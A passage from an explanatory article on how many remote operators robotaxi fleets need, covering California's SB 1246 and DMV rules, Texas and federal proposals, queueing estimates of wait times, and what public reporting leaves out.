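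Neither UN Regulation 157 nor the newer UN rules on fully autonomous driving give a remote operations center a ready-made limit.

#### How many operators

An early version of SB 1246 would have required at least one remote operator for every three vehicles. Senator Cortese's office said in *No Driver, No Oversight?* that the bill would end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles. For a fleet of 3,000, a one-to-three ratio would have meant 1,000 operators on duty, compared with the roughly 70 that Waymo reported.

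Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio ignored how often vehicles request help and treated remote drivers and advisers alike. The objection is sound. The ratio would be wasteful for a large fleet, and it would still allow some long waits in a small one. A company with three robots and one operator would comply, but if each robot requested help once an hour and each request took a minute on average, between 4 and 5 requests in 1,000 would wait more than two minutes.

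The law that passed contains no ratio, although GovBuddy's summary of it still lists one. It requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they identify in their own planning. A company that underestimates how many vehicles could request help at once will therefore underestimate the capacity it has to provide.

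The California DMV likewise sets no ratio in its current rules. It requires companies, in both testing and commercial service, to describe how they assign requests and how they decide how many remote assistants to have available. It can also intervene indirectly by ordering a company to run fewer vehicles, avoid certain roads or operate for fewer hours. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports a road restriction imposed because of how the cars drove rather than how long they waited.

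#### Texas and Washington

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders, and now requires licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency response plan can help a blocked ambulance, but a planner still needs a separate limit for a robot waiting where no responder has noticed it.

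Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he was preparing a bill on operators' locations and qualifications, network latency, and reporting. He also asked the federal road safety agency to investigate. Latency is a tiny part of most waits for advice, so reporting rules that included time in the queue could do more good than a latency limit.

### What outsiders cannot check

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their operators intervene, so outsiders can only guess at the request rate behind a staffing ratio. Waymo's 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, could be handling very different rates. Suppose the agents are busy 80 percent of the time. If a request takes 30 seconds, they can handle about 6,700 an hour, or more than two per vehicle. If it takes three minutes, they can handle about 1,100 an hour, or roughly one per vehicle every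 2 hours 40 minutes.

Companies can fairly object that the public would treat a high request rate as proof of a bad vehicle. They could address this by publishing the rate with handling times and the distribution of waits for each kind of location, or by giving these figures to a regulator in confidence.

California's data will leave out much of this. The immobilization report covers vehicles that stop in an active lane and that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks the lane for ten minutes, receives advice and drives on apparently doesn't count, but the form lists a remote assistant's command as one way to clear a lane, so the boundary is unclear. If such cars don't count, the San Francisco blackout would have produced about 63 reports for 1,593 stops.

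From July 2028, companies must also send the department quarterly records of technicians' response times, obstructions, crashes and requests from emergency officials, and the department will publish summaries for each company. The required records don't include how often vehicles request help or how long they wait for an operator, so cities will see how quickly someone came to remove a stuck vehicle but not how long it had been requesting help before that.
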